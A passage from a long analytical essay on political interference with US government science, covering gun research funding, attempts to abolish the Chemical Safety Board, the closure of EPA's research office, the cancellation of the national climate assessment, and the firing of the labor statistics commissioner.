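A chilling effect caused some of that fall. The Trace (2016) quotes Rosenberg saying "it was the leadership of CDC" who stopped the work, and other former officials agreed. But Congress had also taken the money away, so fear cannot explain all of the 90% fall.

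Congress provided $25 million for gun research in December 2019, and RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* notes that publications increased as federal money returned. But by Lott's count, medical articles on guns had already reached 121 in 2013 and 196 in 2014, too soon for the federal grants that followed the Newtown shooting to have had much effect. Private money was also growing. According to Giffords, a gun-control group, Arnold Ventures gave $20 million in 2018 to start a research fund. The early increase is rough evidence that researchers outside the government were willing to study guns when public interest rose, even though the Dickey Amendment was still in force.

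### How far the fear spreads

The 2003 controversy gives the best estimate of how many researchers censor themselves without being punished, because NIH punished nobody. About 20 respondents (24%) dropped or redesigned studies. The share among all 162 researchers sent the questionnaire would be 12% if none of the 80 who didn't respond did the same, and 24% if they did so at the same rate as respondents. Members of Congress had publicly challenged the grants of only ten researchers, so the work of at least ten of the 20 appeared only on the list that an aide had sent by mistake.

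A reasonable estimate is that between one in eight and one in four scientists whose work is singled out in a political attack will change what they study, even if they keep their funding. About twice as many will change how they describe their work. The estimate is based on one controversy and on the researchers' own explanations, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

No survey supports a similar figure for scientists whose work was never singled out. The number of articles on guns stayed roughly level while the CDC's spending on the subject fell by over 90%, which suggests that the effect is considerably weaker among scientists who are not directly targeted. But most of those articles probably came from people whom the CDC neither employed nor funded. A scientist at a government agency cannot take a project to another funder and keep the same job, so the proportion who censor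 themselves may well be higher there than among the university researchers singled out in 2003.

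## 2017 to 2026: Repeated proposals to abolish the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or Chemical Safety Board, is a small federal agency that investigates explosions, leaks and other accidents at chemical plants. President Trump has proposed closing it in all six of his budget requests since 2017, and Congress has so far kept it open. Despite the threat of closure, the board warned in 2026 that the administration's plan to loosen accident-prevention rules would be "a significant step backwards", according to the West Virginia news outlet Mountain State Spotlight. That warning came nine years after the first request for closure, so it cannot be the original reason for the requests. The administration seems to object to having an independent accident investigator at all, whatever the investigator finds.

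### What the board does

Congress created the board in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, after growing frustration that existing agencies were not investigating major chemical accidents properly. It began work in 1998 and has fewer than 50 employees. Congress modeled it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes. Neither board can fine anyone or issue regulations.

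Two regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also investigate chemical accidents, but they mainly check whether the company broke an existing rule. The Chemical Safety Board looks for root causes, which can include problems no rule covers, Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, told Mountain State Spotlight. After a toxic release killed a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, in 2010, the board blamed a lack of planning, poor communication between operators, and delayed maintenance, all of which a plant could have while still complying with the regulations.

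One of the board's larger investigations followed a 2013 explosion at a fertilizer storage facility in West, Texas, which killed 15 people. Johnnie Banks, an investigator who worked on it, described the board's usual procedure in The Seattle Times' *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*. For a major accident, the board may send about 20 investigators to examine the physical evidence and interview workers, sometimes with help from outside experts. They then go through documents and records and draft a report, which people inside and outside the agency review. The process may take more than a year. The board concluded that the West disaster had been preventable, pointed to poor training and local zoning, and issued nonbinding recommendations.

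The board has issued more than 1,000 recommendations, and Mountain State Spotlight reports that companies, trade associations and state regulators adopted many of them. The accidents this prevented are much harder to count.

The Chemical Safety Board does not investigate most of the chemical accidents reported to it. Catherine Sandoval, a board member until 2025, told The Seattle Times that companies report about eight a month. In early June 2026 the board had nine investigations open. If each takes about a year, the board investigates roughly nine accidents a year, or about one in ten of those reported.

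### Six requests for closure

Trump sought to close the board in every year of his first term, and Congress funded it each time. Its budget had reached $14.4 million by fiscal 2023 and stayed there for three years. *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026), an article by King & Spalding, a law firm that advises chemical companies, describes how the proposal returned in May 2025, when the administration asked for only enough money to shut the board down.

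The two chambers then disagreed on the board's funding. On July 22, 2025, the House Appropriations Committee approved about $8.2 million by 33 votes to 28, according to Safety+Health's *House committee approves bill with Chemical Safety Board funding*. Two days later, the Senate committee approved $14.4 million by 26 to 2, according to the magazine's *Senate committee advances bill that would preserve Chemical Safety Board funding*. The final law provided $14 million.

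In April 2026 the administration again requested no funding for the board, now for fiscal 2027, and in May a House subcommittee again proposed $8.2 million. Safety+Health calculated that this was a cut of about 41% from the 2026 budget of $14 million. Some news reports instead compared it with $14.4 million, the budget up to 2025. The full House committee dropped the cut on June 3. The Congressional Research Service's *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies* (2026) lists $14 million in the bill that the committee sent to the House.

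| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Close the board, in all four years | Funded it every year |
| 2022 to 2025 | No proposal to close it | Funded it, at $14.4 million a year from 2023 |
| 2026 | Closing costs only | House committee $8.2 million, Senate committee $14.4 million, final law $14.0 million |
| 2027 | Zero | House subcommittee $8.2 million, full House committee $14.0 million, no full-year law by mid-November 2026 |

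Congress did not finish the 2027 spending bills on time. Trump signed a stopgap on September 2 that lasts until December 11 at the latest, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The stopgap generally continues the previous year's funding, so the board can keep spending at a rate of about $14 million a year. On November 12 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that funds the board.

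### Hostility to the board or to its findings

No official seems to have named a report that provoked the proposals to abolish the board. The president's Office of Management and Budget gave its reasons to Sherwood (2026) in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*. It called the board "an unconstitutional independent agency" that intrudes on the president's control of the executive branch, and said it duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. The administration has also complained that the board produces "unprompted studies" and recommends regulation.

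The claim of duplication is weak. EPA and OSHA look for violations rather than root causes, and the administration's 2027 budget would also have cut EPA's funding by 52% and OSHA's by 7.5%. If the administration had wanted those agencies to take over the board's investigations, it would presumably have left them the money. If Congress gave EPA the job of finding root causes and the staff to do it, EPA would have to investigate accidents that its own rules had failed to prevent, and part of the board's purpose is to hold regulators, as well as companies, to account.

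The constitutional objection would apply to any agency whose leaders the president does not control, and the administration may well believe it. But three of the board's five seats are vacant, and Trump could have filled them, with the Senate's consent, to give his own appointees a majority. He has not tried, so apparently he would rather abolish the board than control it.

Of the stated reasons, the complaint about "unprompted studies" comes closest to an objection to findings. But the law that created the board requires it to investigate accidental releases and report on them. If the board waited for an invitation, it would depend on the companies and regulators it might have to criticize. The administration is therefore objecting more to how Congress designed the board than to any conclusion the board has reached.

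The timing also counts against retaliation. Trump first proposed abolishing the board in the year he took office and has repeated the proposal in each of his budgets since, regardless of what the board had recently published. If a report had provoked the proposals, they should have started soon after it appeared and might have stopped once the anger faded. The House subcommittee's proposal for 2027 matched the figure that the House committee had approved the previous July. The subcommittee probably just reused that figure, so its proposal is unlikely to be a response to the board's criticism in 2026.

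Comparison with other agencies gives mixed evidence that the board was singled out. The president's 2027 request would have cut the bill that funds the board by 18% overall and eliminated the board's own funding. But it also sought no money for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute, or for an institute of Native American arts with a budget about the same size as the board's. Since neither investigates chemical plants, their inclusion suggests that the administration was getting rid of small agencies that it considered unnecessary.

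The subcommittee's cut looks more selective. The full committee's bill reduced EPA's funding by 20% and that of the national arts and humanities endowments by 35%, both less than the 41% proposed for the board. Mike Simpson, the Idaho Republican who chairs the subcommittee, defended the bill's reductions in general as fiscally responsible, but his office did not answer The Seattle Times' questions about the board. Cutting the board's funding would have saved $5.8 million in a bill of nearly $43 billion. Such a small saving is a poor explanation for the cut, although the subcommittee might have wanted to satisfy the president without closing the board.

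The evidence that a finding provoked the requests is weak. The objection to studies that recommend regulation may reflect a wish to prevent future findings, but, as with Canada's Experimental Lakes Area, there is no sign that anyone in government was worried about a particular planned investigation. A general dislike of regulation does not fully explain the requests either. Barab finds them puzzling because the board mostly offers guidance and advice, which Trump officials have said they prefer to aggressive enforcement.

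The Chemical Safety Board still criticizes the administration, perhaps partly because it has little to gain from silence. The administration wants to end all of the board's work, so the board cannot give up a small controversial program to protect the rest, as the health research agency AHCPR and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could in the 1990s. The board's two remaining members are also nominees of President Biden and may have disagreed with the new policy anyway.

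### Longview

On May 26, 2026, a tank ruptured at the Nippon Dynawave Packaging paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The 900,000-gallon tank held "white liquor", a caustic liquid used in making paper. The board opened an investigation within a day.

Sherwood reports that the board's investigations generally take six to 18 months, so the Longview investigation would probably end between late November 2026 and late November 2027. When it began, the board had money only until September 30, 2026. An 18-month investigation would need money from three fiscal years, and the president had already asked Congress to provide nothing for the second, fiscal year 2027.

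The subcommittee's $8.2 million would have kept the board open but made its work much harder. If staff had fallen in proportion to the budget, the board would have gone from 50 employees to about 29, and sending 20 investigators to one major accident would have taken two-thirds of them. The board already had eight other investigations open, including one into a fatal leak at a pulp mill in Maine. Former members and investigators warned that a cut could delay or narrow the Longview report, or even prevent the board from finishing it.

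Eight days after the accident, the full House Appropriations Committee approved $14 million for the board, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The Republican majority made the change with little publicity. The committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Interior and Environment Appropriations Act* (2026) lists only two adopted amendments and does not mention the board in its description of either. Both passed by voice vote, so no member had to go on record as reversing the cut.

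The accident very likely influenced the committee, which had kept the same figure of $8.2 million less than a year earlier. This time Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, a Democratic committee member who represents Longview, had publicly promised to fight for the board's money. The Republicans rejected many other Democratic amendments at the same meeting, so they presumably had their own reasons for accepting this one. Few members would have wanted to defend a 41% cut to the agency that was investigating 11 deaths.

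But Longview probably affected when the House dropped the cut more than whether the board would get its money. The year before, the House had proposed the same figure, and Congress still provided $14 million. Members may also have seen little point in repeating an argument they had lost in January.

### The board's defenders

Patty Murray of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, takes credit for the board's survival in fiscal 2026. "I stopped him," she said of Trump. But the final package passed the House by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. These votes are poor evidence of enthusiasm for the board, because the package also funded several much larger agencies. They show that most Republicans were not prepared to hold up a spending law over the board's $14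 million. Neither was Trump, who signed it.

Some Republicans have a local reason to support the board. It has investigated eight accidents in West Virginia since 2008, and in 2026 a chemical leak at the Ames Goldsmith plant there killed two workers and injured dozens. A spokesperson for Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican senator from the state, told Mountain State Spotlight that Capito had long supported the board, but did not say whether the senator would back Trump's proposal this time.

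The chemical industry has also supported the board, even though the board investigates its companies. Companies can learn from a competitor's accident, and the board cannot fine them, so a plant owner might reasonably prefer its investigations to another visit from a regulator. Insurers and medical societies helped to save AHCPR in 1995, but the Chemical Safety Board has support that AHCPR lacked, from the industry most likely to resent its findings.

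### What the failed proposals still cost

The board's budget has barely fallen, but a request for closure does harm even when Congress rejects it. The administration published its plan to close the board in May 2025, and nearly eight months passed before Trump signed the law that kept it open. The government shut down for 43 days in that period. The administration requested closure again in April 2026. An engineer considering a job at the board would have had to consider that it might not exist in a year, and managers had to start long investigations without knowing whether they could finish them.

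A flat budget also buys less each year. If prices rose by 3% a year after 2023, the $14 million for 2026 would be worth about $12.8 million in 2023 dollars, 11% less than the board received that year. Former members told The Seattle Times that inflation had already strained the board's resources.

The empty seats may do more lasting damage. Sandoval joined the board in February 2023 and left in July 2025, about halfway through the five-year term. By June 2026 only two members remained. Some former members said political disputes had made it hard to keep stable leadership and had sometimes delayed investigations and recommendations. The board did not clear its backlog of old investigations until 2023, two years after Trump's first term ended.

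These problems began before the proposals to close the board, though the proposals probably contributed to them. Beth Rosenberg, another former member, left in May 2014 after only 16 months, almost three years before Trump became president. The board was therefore already having trouble keeping members, and it is unclear how much of the later delay the proposals caused.

Gluesenkamp Perez wants the administration to fill the three seats, preferably with people who have worked in mills. Congress cannot fill them itself. If Trump and his successors nominate nobody, the board will have no members once the last two terms run out, even if Congress still gives it $14 million a year.

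## 2017 to 2026: EPA research and the national climate assessment

President Trump tried to close the Chemical Safety Board by asking Congress to stop funding it, but Congress refused. In his second term, his administration closed a much larger body, the research office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), without waiting for Congress to agree. It also stopped work on the national climate assessment, a report that a 1990 law requires. Both the office and the assessment had survived his first term, although he had asked Congress to cut the office's budget by almost half.

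### The research office and the climate report

EPA limits pollution of air, water and land, and several laws require it to use science to do this. From its creation in 1970, the agency kept most of its research in the Office of Research and Development, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing Environmental Protection Through Science and Technology* (2026), a briefing paper for a June 2026 hearing. The office's scientists studied how pollutants affect people and ecosystems, but it had no power to regulate, and other parts of EPA decided whether to act on the results. In *Ranking Member Amo's Opening Statement at EPA Research and Technology Hearing* (2026), Amo credits the office with helping to identify lead in drinking water and with developing the science to detect PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

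The office's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) program assessed how harmful individual chemicals are. EPA and other federal and state agencies used the results in regulation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Eliminated Office of Research and Development* (2026). A finding that a chemical was more dangerous than previously thought could lead to stricter limits and higher costs for its makers and users. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell describes a "long-standing assault" on the office's assessment policies.

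The U.S. Global Change Research Program, which coordinates climate research across more than a dozen federal agencies, produces the national climate assessment for the president and Congress about every four years. The fifth edition, in 2023, had 32 chapters and drew on 500 authors, according to Meteorological Technology International's *US government releases the Fifth National Climate Assessment report*. Hersher (2025) reports in *Trump administration cancels the National Climate Assessment* that the authors are unpaid volunteers. A couple of dozen paid staff set up their meetings, enforced deadlines and organized reviews by other scientists and the public. Town planners use the report to decide where to build roads and homes. Judges use it in environmental cases, and it has supported federal limits on greenhouse gases.

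### The first term

Trump's first budget outline, in March 2017, proposed about $250 million for the research office, a cut of $233 million, and a 31% cut for EPA as a whole. Congress instead kept EPA's regular budget at about $8.1 billion. In his next three requests, Trump proposed cutting the agency by roughly a quarter to a third, and Congress rejected those cuts too. By fiscal 2021 EPA had about $9.2 billion. The agency did change the research office's structure, announcing a reorganization that it said would help the office support the agency's mission (EPA 2019), but the office remained separate from the staff who wrote the rules.

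The fourth climate assessment was awkward for Trump, who was promoting coal and oil, because it projected that climate change would cost some sectors of the US economy hundreds of billions of dollars a year by the end of the century if emissions kept growing at historic rates. The administration published it on November 23, 2018, the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans follow the news. Many people took the date as an attempt to bury the findings, according to Idaho Learning News' *Fired by President Trump, 175 Climate Scientists Published the Report Anyway* (2026), which misdates the release to 2017. When reporters asked Trump about the economic projections three days later, he said, "I don't believe it."

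Even so, the public could read the report, and the program that wrote it remained in place and produced the 2023 edition. Trump did not punish anyone for the 2018 findings at the time.

### How EPA closed the research office

In January 2025, the second Trump administration began shutting down EPA research that touched on climate change or environmental justice, the study of how pollution affects poor and minority communities. SEJ's *An EPA Researcher Details the Agency's Assault on Science* (2026) reports that Thomas Luben, an air quality researcher who had worked at EPA for 18 years, objected and lost his job for it.

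By March EPA was considering closing its whole research office. The agency planned to cut 50% to 75% of the office's 1,540 positions, according to documents described in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Weighs Axing Research Office Key to Agency Rulemaking* (2025). On May 2 Lee Zeldin, the EPA administrator, announced that he would move scientists into the offices that regulate air, water, chemicals and waste. He would also set up a small research unit, the Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, within his own office. On the same day Trump asked Congress to cut the research office's funding by $235 million, according to iNFOnews' *EPA announces broad reorganization that includes shuffle of scientific research*.

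That request was for fiscal 2026, but EPA announced layoffs at the office on July 18, before the fiscal year had begun and long before Congress had decided on the request. It began reassigning the office's scientists on September 22. At a House hearing in January 2026, some Republicans repeated EPA's claim that it was not dismantling the office. Lofgren (2026), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at EPA Research and Technology Hearing*, notes that EPA formally told the committee 36 days later, on February 13, that the office had closed.

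The number of staff afterwards is less certain than the 1,540 positions before. Truthout's *Trump’s Attack on Science Escalates With Firing of Entire National Science Board* (2026), citing a New York Times article, says EPA had laid off, pushed into retirement or reassigned over 1,500 of the office's scientists, and that fewer than 10% remained at the agency. The 10% figure cannot be right if many of the reassigned scientists still worked for EPA in other jobs, though fewer than 10% may have stayed in research. One reassigned scientist, a lung doctor, now had a financial job, and another, an epidemiologist, now issued permits for hazardous waste.

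EPA gives a more favorable account. Maureen Gwinn, a toxicologist who had been acting head of the old office, became the senior scientist in the new one. In *Draft Opening Testimony*, Gwinn (2026) told the committee that the regulatory offices now had more scientists than before. This is probably true, since EPA had moved scientists there, but they may not still have been doing research.

### Money without the office

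In January 2026 Congress gave EPA about $8.8 billion for the fiscal year, around 4% less than the year before, although the president had asked for a cut of more than half. Three weeks after he signed the law, EPA told the House committee that its main research office no longer existed.

Congress had protected EPA's total budget but not the jobs in its laboratories, so the agency could close the office without refusing to spend the money. EPA can spend its whole appropriation and still do much less research, for instance by paying a lung specialist to do financial work.

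Some science funding may have gone unspent elsewhere. According to Federal News Network's *Federal science agencies facing a ‘generational loss,’ nonprofit says* (2026), science agencies committed $112.6 billion to project grants in fiscal 2025, 24% less than in 2024, although Congress had kept most agencies close to their earlier funding. The 2024 figure probably included some large one-off grants under the infrastructure and climate laws, which would explain part of the fall.

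Democrats on the House science committee argued that EPA needed Congress's permission to close the office, which they called "enshrined in statute" in a March 2025 letter to Zeldin (House Science Committee Democrats 2025). But the committee's briefing paper describes a 1981 law that requires a separately identified program of long-term research, not necessarily an office with a particular name. It also says that 15% of EPA's research money must go to long-term work. EPA can argue that the new unit and the regulatory offices together satisfy the first requirement. The second may be harder to meet, because the new unit concentrates on applied projects that regulators want now.

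Trump's first-term proposals needed congressional approval, so a majority could stop them mostly by repeating the previous year's budget. In 2025 the administration used layoffs and reorganization instead, and a majority that wanted to keep the office would have had to pass a new law or win in court while the scientists were leaving. A later Congress can fund a new laboratory, but it may not be able to rehire scientists who have retired or found other work.

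### Research that needs political approval

Gwinn also wrote an internal memo requiring political leaders to approve the new unit's scientific work, so there would be "no surprises". At the June 2026 hearing, she said she wrote it after talking to senior officials about keeping research "in agreement with administration priorities". When a Democrat asked whether EPA had delayed, changed or refused projects for political reasons, she said there had been some delays to work related to subjects that an executive order had stopped. Nextgov's *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (2026) reported that she promised to provide examples later.

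Any agency sets priorities, and a minister or administrator can reasonably ask for warning before a major report comes out. A rule that research must agree with the government's priorities goes much further, because it gives a scientist who expects a surprising result a reason not to propose the study. In the 2018 survey of federal agencies, EPA scientists reported more interference than most of their colleagues, when they still had an independent office.

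The nonprofit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility counted 61 peer-reviewed studies published by EPA scientists in 2026 by early May, compared with 339 in all of 2024. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 180, a fall of nearly half from 2024. Research often takes years to reach a journal, so many of the 61 studies were probably under way before EPA closed the office. The effect on new research may take longer to appear and could be larger. When Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the science committee, asked Gwinn whether EPA science had got better or worse since the reorganization, she said it was too early to tell.

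### The missing cancer estimates

EPA can also withhold a result without banning anyone from publishing it. Since 2002 the agency had regularly released estimates of how much toxic air pollution raises the risk of cancer in each neighborhood. The 2026 release came in April, a year late, and omitted the estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't* (2026) says this was the first release in nearly 25 years without them.

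EPA still published the concentrations of nearly 200 pollutants at more than eight million locations. Scientists estimate the cancer risk from a pollutant by multiplying its concentration by a factor for how strongly it causes cancer. Suppose that breathing one microgram of a chemical per cubic meter of air for a lifetime causes three extra cancers per 1,000 people. In a town with 0.02 micrograms per cubic meter, the extra risk is six in 100,000. If a second pollutant adds five in 100,000, the total is 11 in 100,000, just above EPA's usual limit of one in 10,000. Neither pollutant would look alarming on its own, and most residents could not work out the total risk from a table of concentrations.

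The estimates had affected policy before. In 2023 Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists used them to map plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a potent carcinogen. The map showed 23 plants that EPA had linked to elevated cancer risk, and campaigners used it to press for tighter limits on the gas. Minovi said in Grist's *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* that people living near pollution would lose the most from the omission.

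An EPA spokesperson told Grist that the agency would keep posting emissions and concentrations, but did not explain why the risk estimates were missing or say whether EPA still calculated them. Denice Ross, a former US chief data scientist, distinguishes data that the administration removes for conflicting with its priorities from data that disappears because staff have left. The year's delay suggests a staff shortage, but EPA had already done the harder work of estimating concentrations across the country, and multiplying them by existing cancer factors should have added little work. The agency had also edited some web pages on pollutants such as ethylene oxide, removing information on cancer and emphasizing the pollutants' industrial uses. The omission therefore seems more likely to be deliberate than accidental, but this is only an inference without EPA's internal records.

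Tai Lung, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' article, used to run another EPA data tool. The administration suspended him and 170 colleagues, which gives him a personal reason to be critical, but anyone can check whether the estimates are in the release.

### Ending one climate assessment and starting another

Most of the climate program's staff worked under a five-year contract, due to run until spring 2026, between NASA and the consulting firm ICF International. NASA cancelled the contract in April 2025, and most of the staff lost their jobs, according to Science News' *Losing a key U.S. climate report would hurt future disaster prep*. Several hundred volunteers still faced the deadline set by the 1990 law, with almost nobody to organize their work. On April 9, Eos' *U.S. National Climate Assessment Likely Dead After Contract Canceled* (2025) quoted Keenan, who helped write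 the previous edition, as saying that without the staff "nothing's moving forward".

On April 28 the administration dismissed the authors too. TRT World's *Trump administration fires authors of US climate report, jeopardising key assessment* reported that the administration had emailed the roughly 400 contributors to say it was reevaluating the report's scope and releasing them from their roles. The sixth edition was due in 2027, so their work was still at an early stage.

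The administration also shut down the website that held all five past editions, according to Infobae's *Trump designó a Matthew Wielicki para dirigir el programa federal de investigación* (2026). Copies of the reports survive elsewhere.

In July 2026 the White House revived the program under Matthew Wielicki, a former University of Alabama geochemist, as Waldman first reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* (2026). Wielicki has attributed global warming to increased solar radiation instead of carbon dioxide, contrary to the scientific consensus. He has also used the social network X to ask for ideas for the next assessment, according to Common Dreams' *'Like Putting a Flat Earther in Charge of NASA'*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called him "an honest scientist who follows the data wherever it leads". In September Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science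 committee, asked the White House science office to remove Wielicki, according to her office's *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki as Leader of Climate Research* (2026).

Some of the dismissed authors have continued their work outside government. *Research Priorities for Robust Climate Assessments in the United States* (2026) draws on their expertise to identify research since 2023 that future assessments should cover. It is part of the U.S. Climate Collection, a series that does not replace the federal report, according to UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*. The authors can still publish in journals, but their work lacks the official standing that made the federal assessment useful in court.

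### The administration's reasons

EPA mostly defended its reorganization as a way to save money and bring scientists closer to the people who use their work. EPA (2025) put the savings from the whole restructuring at $748.8 million. Zeldin had earlier promised at least $300 million a year without giving details. These savings are somewhat at odds with Gwinn's assurance that the science remains strong, because keeping more of the old office's scientists reduced what EPA saved by closing it.

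The organizational argument for closing the office is better. The Government Accountability Office and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had criticized EPA research for years, including the IRIS program and the research office's isolation from regulators. Babin said that putting scientists in the regulatory offices would reduce duplication and help them communicate. But the committee's briefing paper summarizes a National Academies report that recommended wider consultation, more consistent methods and better communication, all of which EPA could have achieved without closing the office. Moving research under the administrator also removed the separation that let scientists report results without first asking the people who wanted a particular rule.

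Republicans also objected to the research itself. Trump's May 2025 budget request criticized climate and environmental justice research, as well as modeling that it described as too cautious and that influenced regulations. The Office of Rep. Van Epps' *Rep. Van Epps Condemns the Biden EPA’s Overreach* repeats the claims that EPA's research office did research Congress had not authorized and that this research drove regulation. The 1981 law weakens the first claim because it required EPA to do long-term research not tied to any rule. The second claim is an objection to the consequences of the office's findings.

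EPA's research office disappeared altogether, a far greater loss than comparable bodies suffered. The federal workforce as a whole had shrunk by about 12% by February 2026, and science-related agencies had lost about 118,000 people, or 14%, leaving 726,000. EPA had 16,155 staff in January 2025 (EPOnline, *EPA Announces Workforce Cuts, $748M in Projected Savings*, 2025), and by that July it had eliminated or reassigned over 3,700 positions, about 23% (ASSP, *EPA Announces Workforce Restructuring and Staff Reductions*, 2025). However, the federal agency for mental health and addiction services lost nearly 42% of its staff, so a deep cut does not prove that anyone resented an agency's findings.

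No single finding seems to have led to the closure. EPA was planning it within two months of the inauguration, too soon to be responding to anything the office published under Zeldin. A wish to deregulate explains most of the evidence, but it could also be a motive for cutting research. EPA must use the best available science, so an administration that wants weaker rules has a reason to want less research showing that pollution is harmful. There is fairly strong evidence that officials wanted to prevent such findings, but only weak evidence that they were punishing a particular one.

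The motive is clearer for the climate assessment because Russell Vought, who became Trump's budget director again in 2025, had written it down beforehand. He wrote a chapter of Project 2025, a set of plans for a conservative administration that the Heritage Foundation published in 2023. As quoted by Scientific American, he complained that the climate program's actions "can frustrate successful litigation defense", meaning that opponents could use the government's own report against it in court. He proposed that the White House budget office help choose the authors. The administration later did something close to this when it dismissed the existing authors and appointed a critic of climate science to run the program.

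Spring and Waldvogel report in *White House appoints climate science critic to lead key climate program* that the White House has said the program was "a vehicle for political agendas instead of sound science". Officials may believe this, but federal experts, outside scientists and the public had all reviewed the 2023 assessment. If the administration was worried about bias, it could have added critics to the next team or ordered another review. Instead, it dismissed every author before they had finished a draft.

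In 2025 the Energy Department tried to correct the supposed bias by publishing a report by five climate skeptics. Many scientists criticized the report, and a court later ruled that the department had broken the law by assembling the group in secret. The evidence of retaliation against the national assessment is therefore strong, although it was aimed at the assessment's conclusions over many years rather than at one chapter or number. If Wielicki's edition goes through the same open reviews as the 2023 edition, the White House's complaint about bias will be easier to believe.

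## 2025 to 2026: The firing of the US labor statistics commissioner

President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, within hours of a weak jobs report, and said publicly that he was doing it because of her agency's numbers. The bureau, part of the Labor Department, measures employment, wages and prices. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses the bureau's figures when setting interest rates. The EPA, by contrast, took several months to close its research office, and officials never named a result that had provoked them.

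### August 1, 2025

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its monthly employment report, *The Employment Situation* (2025), at 8:30 a.m. on Friday, August 1. Employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, a low number, but the revisions to earlier months were more striking. The bureau lowered the gain for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and the gain for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000 jobs. Average growth from May to July was now about 35,000 jobs a month, compared with about 121,000 using the old figures for May and June.

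Trump announced the dismissal on social media later that day. Jacobson (2025) quotes him as telling his staff to fire "this Biden Political Appointee, IMMEDIATELY". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires top labor statistics official after weak jobs report*, he also claimed that McEntarfer had "faked the Jobs Numbers before the Election" to help Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes his claim that the new figures were "rigged in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad". *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025) noted that he offered no evidence.

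The claim about the election reverses the order of events. According to a Good Morning America fact check, the bureau announced on August 21, 2024, less than three months before the vote, that employers had added 818,000 fewer jobs over the previous year than it had reported. In February 2025, after Trump took office, it reduced that revision to 589,000. Someone trying to help Harris would have published the smaller revision before the election.

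### How the bureau counts jobs

Each month the bureau asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that included the 12th. It calculates growth only from employers that report two months in a row. The first estimate usually comes out on the first Friday of the next month, after 10 to 16 days of collecting replies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), in 2024 an average of 60.4% of participating employers had replied by the first estimate. The share rose to 89% by the second estimate, a month later, and to 90.9% by the third.

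The United States has roughly 160 million nonfarm jobs, so the 133,000 that the bureau cut from June's gain was less than 0.1% of the total. But the headline figure is the change in that total from one month to the next, and a tiny percentage error in either month's total can be larger than the change itself. The bureau considers a monthly change statistically significant only if it reaches about 136,000. The original gains for May and June barely passed that threshold, and the revised ones were too small to distinguish from zero.

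Late replies change the estimate most when late employers differ from those that reply on time. Bureau researchers have found no consistent pattern among private firms, but government employers often reply late, and government jobs made up nearly half of the May and June revisions. Horrigan (2025), in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, attributes about 40% of June's revision to late reports from state and local education. He discloses that he used to run the bureau's employment program.

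School employment is especially hard to estimate because schools lay off staff every summer. Suppose they normally cut 500,000 jobs in June. The bureau adds 500,000 back so that a normal June shows no change. If the schools that reply on time imply a cut of only 440,000, the first estimate shows education gaining 60,000 jobs. If late replies then raise the estimated cut to 500,000, the revised estimate shows no gain.

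The bureau also recalculates the seasonal pattern as new data arrive. Its statisticians can separate the effect of this from that of late replies by comparing a revision before and after seasonal adjustment. In an example from Bureau of Labor Statistics slides, the estimate of job growth over two months rose by 28,000 before adjustment and 56,000 after it, so late replies and new seasonal factors each contributed half. Stephen Miran, who chaired Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, told reporters after the August report that quirks of seasonal adjustment explained about 60% of the revisions.

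Once a year the bureau also checks the survey against the unemployment insurance tax records that nearly all employers have to file. This is called the benchmark revision, and it can reveal errors that the monthly revisions miss.

### What a commissioner controls

The commissioner has no role in producing the jobs estimates and sees them only shortly before their release, according to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025). McEntarfer was the only political appointee in an agency of about 2,000 people. To rig the report, she would have needed career staff to falsify figures for many industries, keep quiet, and make the result agree with the tax records months later.

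Commissioners have more influence over slower decisions, such as which surveys to cut when money is short. They could also push for a change of method. But Brett Matsumoto, who eventually succeeded McEntarfer, told senators that career staff approve such changes and that the bureau announces them in advance, with the supporting research. Changing the method would therefore be a poor way to alter one month's figure.

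Smith reported in *Donald Trump nominates BLS economist Brett Matsumoto to head agency* that former commissioners and economists from across the political spectrum rejected Trump's accusation. Some Republican politicians also rejected it. Senator Cynthia Lummis said, "It's not the statistician's fault if the numbers are accurate," as quoted in Better Markets' *White House Fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner* (2025).

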